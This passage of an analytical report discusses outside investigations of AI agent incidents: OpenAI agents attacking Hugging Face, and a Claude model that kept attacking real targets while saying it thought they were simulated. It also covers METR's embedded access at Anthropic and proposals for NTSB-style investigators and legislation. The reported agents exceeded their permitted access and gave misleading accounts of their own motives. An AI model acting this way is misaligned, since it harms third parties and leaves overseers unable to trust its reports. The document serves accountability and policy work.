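Anthropic had found the first three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, before METR had published anything, Anthropic staff collecting transcripts for METR discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI's first selection had also been badly incomplete. Both companies came to understand their own records better because outsiders were going to use them.

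Anthropic also ran the kind of experiments that METR and Redwood could not run on HPIM. On 30 July it had said that Claude apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, a belief it had stated in its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers later restarted the models partway through their transcripts with different evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and regrets having made strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

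This is a reason for caution about the July findings, because the explanation of why agents attacked Hugging Face rests mostly on what the agents wrote. HPIM's stated motives may well be accurate, since they fit the agents' messages and actions, but Claude's stated reason also looked plausible until somebody tested it.

A second experiment shows that a single transcript is weak evidence of how a model will behave. An unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, but when the researchers reran it, it continued in most cases. The agent on the July board that refused to join the attack might also have acted differently on another run.

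METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by early December. If the first eight weeks started on 9 September, they ended on 4 November.

METR's other recent work at Anthropic gives some idea of what to expect. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review entirely. Anthropic removed nothing, but they had worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal.

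Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the team equipment and desks but can still require it to remove some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto the team's conclusions.

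The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to tell readers about the removal, and listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

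METR got much deeper access than it had at OpenAI, but readers still had to take a lot on trust. That may be unavoidable, because an investigator with deeper access sees more secret material. As in the OpenAI investigation, METR can at least tell readers when its findings depend on missing information. If the new terms also apply to the incident investigation, readers should learn METR's conclusions about Claude but may not learn the reasons for them.

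The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot restrain Anthropic at all, because the company can take back any authority it grants and the two organisations' staff have close social ties. Gyges was answering Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that this comparison fails, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors. But METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish that view but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

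### How accident investigators work

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents whether or not the company agrees. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their complaint that, as far as they know, the only people to examine the July incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Hugging Face examined its own servers without asking OpenAI, but the complaint is fair about everything on OpenAI's side.

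Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It can subpoena evidence and testimony, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it.

The NTSB usually makes the airline and the manufacturer "parties" to the investigation, because they know the aircraft best. They have to send technical experts rather than lawyers, and the experts work under an NTSB investigator. At the end, each party can submit its own proposed findings, which the agency normally makes public. The NTSB's staff do the analysis, its board members vote on the cause, and no company can remove a passage from the report because it is embarrassing. The agency can't force anyone to follow its recommendations.

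OpenAI's researchers did much of what a party's experts would do in an NTSB investigation, and did it well, by explaining how the company's systems worked and how it had put the data together. But the investigation lacked the NTSB's limits on a party's control. OpenAI helped set the questions, kept custody of the evidence, made the main model inaccessible and decided which non-public facts could appear. It also commented on drafts in private, whereas under the NTSB's system readers could have compared its proposed findings with the final ones.

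An AI investigator with similar powers would also need companies to keep the right records. A year before the attack, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposed that developers retain three kinds of information and give it to investigators on request: logs of what an agent did, including its chain of thought; documentation of the system and access to it; and information about the tools the agent used. The paper traces incidents to causes in the system's training and design, the agent's situation, and the agent's own reasoning. METR and Redwood had good evidence on the last two but very little on training and design.

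To protect companies, Arnold and Llerena want each investigation to begin only after a clear trigger and stay "bound to the incident". This limit would need more thought, because an investigator bound to the Hugging Face attack might have missed the German wiki even with every legal power. It would work better if investigators could also demand a list of similar incidents and open a new case when one looked serious.

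### Congress, the states and California

Lawmakers began calling for compulsory measures as soon as OpenAI admitted responsibility. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, demanding mandatory safety testing and "mandatory disclosure of security incidents". According to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, six House members from both parties proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to security audits. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. Regular audits might prevent some incidents, but they are different from a power to investigate after an incident.

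Casar and Representative Doris Matsui had no such power when they asked OpenAI for its incident logs. OpenAI replied on 2 September with a description of its new procedures, under which, for example, staff pause an agent's activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. It did not send the logs, The Next Web (2026) reports, and Casar called the refusal deeply concerning. The three researchers from METR and Redwood Research had therefore seen far more of the evidence than members of Congress could get by asking.

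On 9 September Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had denied METR and Redwood any information, why it had given them data from such a short period, and whether they had received anything about the German wiki. He asked for answers by 24 September and argued for mandatory independent audits under his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its own report. On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing at which METR's president testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

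The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI itself asked Congress that month for national safety rules, including compulsory written notice when a model gets around security controls. Such a rule would help because the public would not have to depend on a victim or a lucky search to hear about an incident. But depending on the wording, a company might decide that it did not have to report something like the agents' use of the further websites, which Reuters described as falling short of hacking. The rule would also not let anyone check whether a notice was accurate.

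A committee with subpoena power could demand the logs that Casar did not get. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported before the November midterm elections that House Democrats were preparing to set up a select committee on AI with that power if they won the chamber. Congress could also subpoena METR's drafts, which presumably contain material that OpenAI later removed. A confidentiality agreement would probably not prevent this, but companies would then have a strong reason not to give METR access again.

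Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve evidence, and 42 attorneys general opened a broader inquiry. On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

The outside report is of limited use for that claim, because METR and Redwood were not allowed to assess OpenAI's safeguards. To show that the attack was foreseeable, the state needs to know what OpenAI's staff noticed beforehand. The company's admissions about the warning signs in May and June are more useful for this than the report. The report could still help California's lawyers decide what else to ask for.

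If the case goes forward, they can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. They could seek the transcripts from May and June, internal messages about the alerts, and perhaps supervised access to HPIM. This could produce much better evidence about OpenAI's conduct than the August investigation did. But the case could take years, and a judge might seal trade secrets, or the two sides might settle before the public sees any of the evidence.

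### The case for voluntary access

Invited investigators can start much sooner. METR and Redwood began work eight days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and had published before Hawley opened his investigation. Speed matters partly because staff remember events more clearly soon afterwards. Arnold and Llerena also point out that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do this work.

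A company may also share more when it isn't preparing a defence. OpenAI let the investigators read an unreleased model's reasoning and question its researchers. Under a subpoena, it would more likely have handed over only what the order required, after legal review. Accident investigators face the same difficulty, and US law partly addresses this by barring NTSB reports from lawsuits for damages. OpenAI's researchers have no such protection, and after California's suit they may be more careful about what they say to outsiders.

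Voluntary access covers only incidents that a company chooses to let outsiders study. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to study an attack that Hugging Face had already made public. OpenAI also knew about the German wiki, but the public learned of it from two people searching the internet. A law could require companies to report incidents and preserve the evidence while still letting invited researchers investigate first. Arnold and Llerena's proposal allows for something like this, since their federal body could work with outside experts such as METR.
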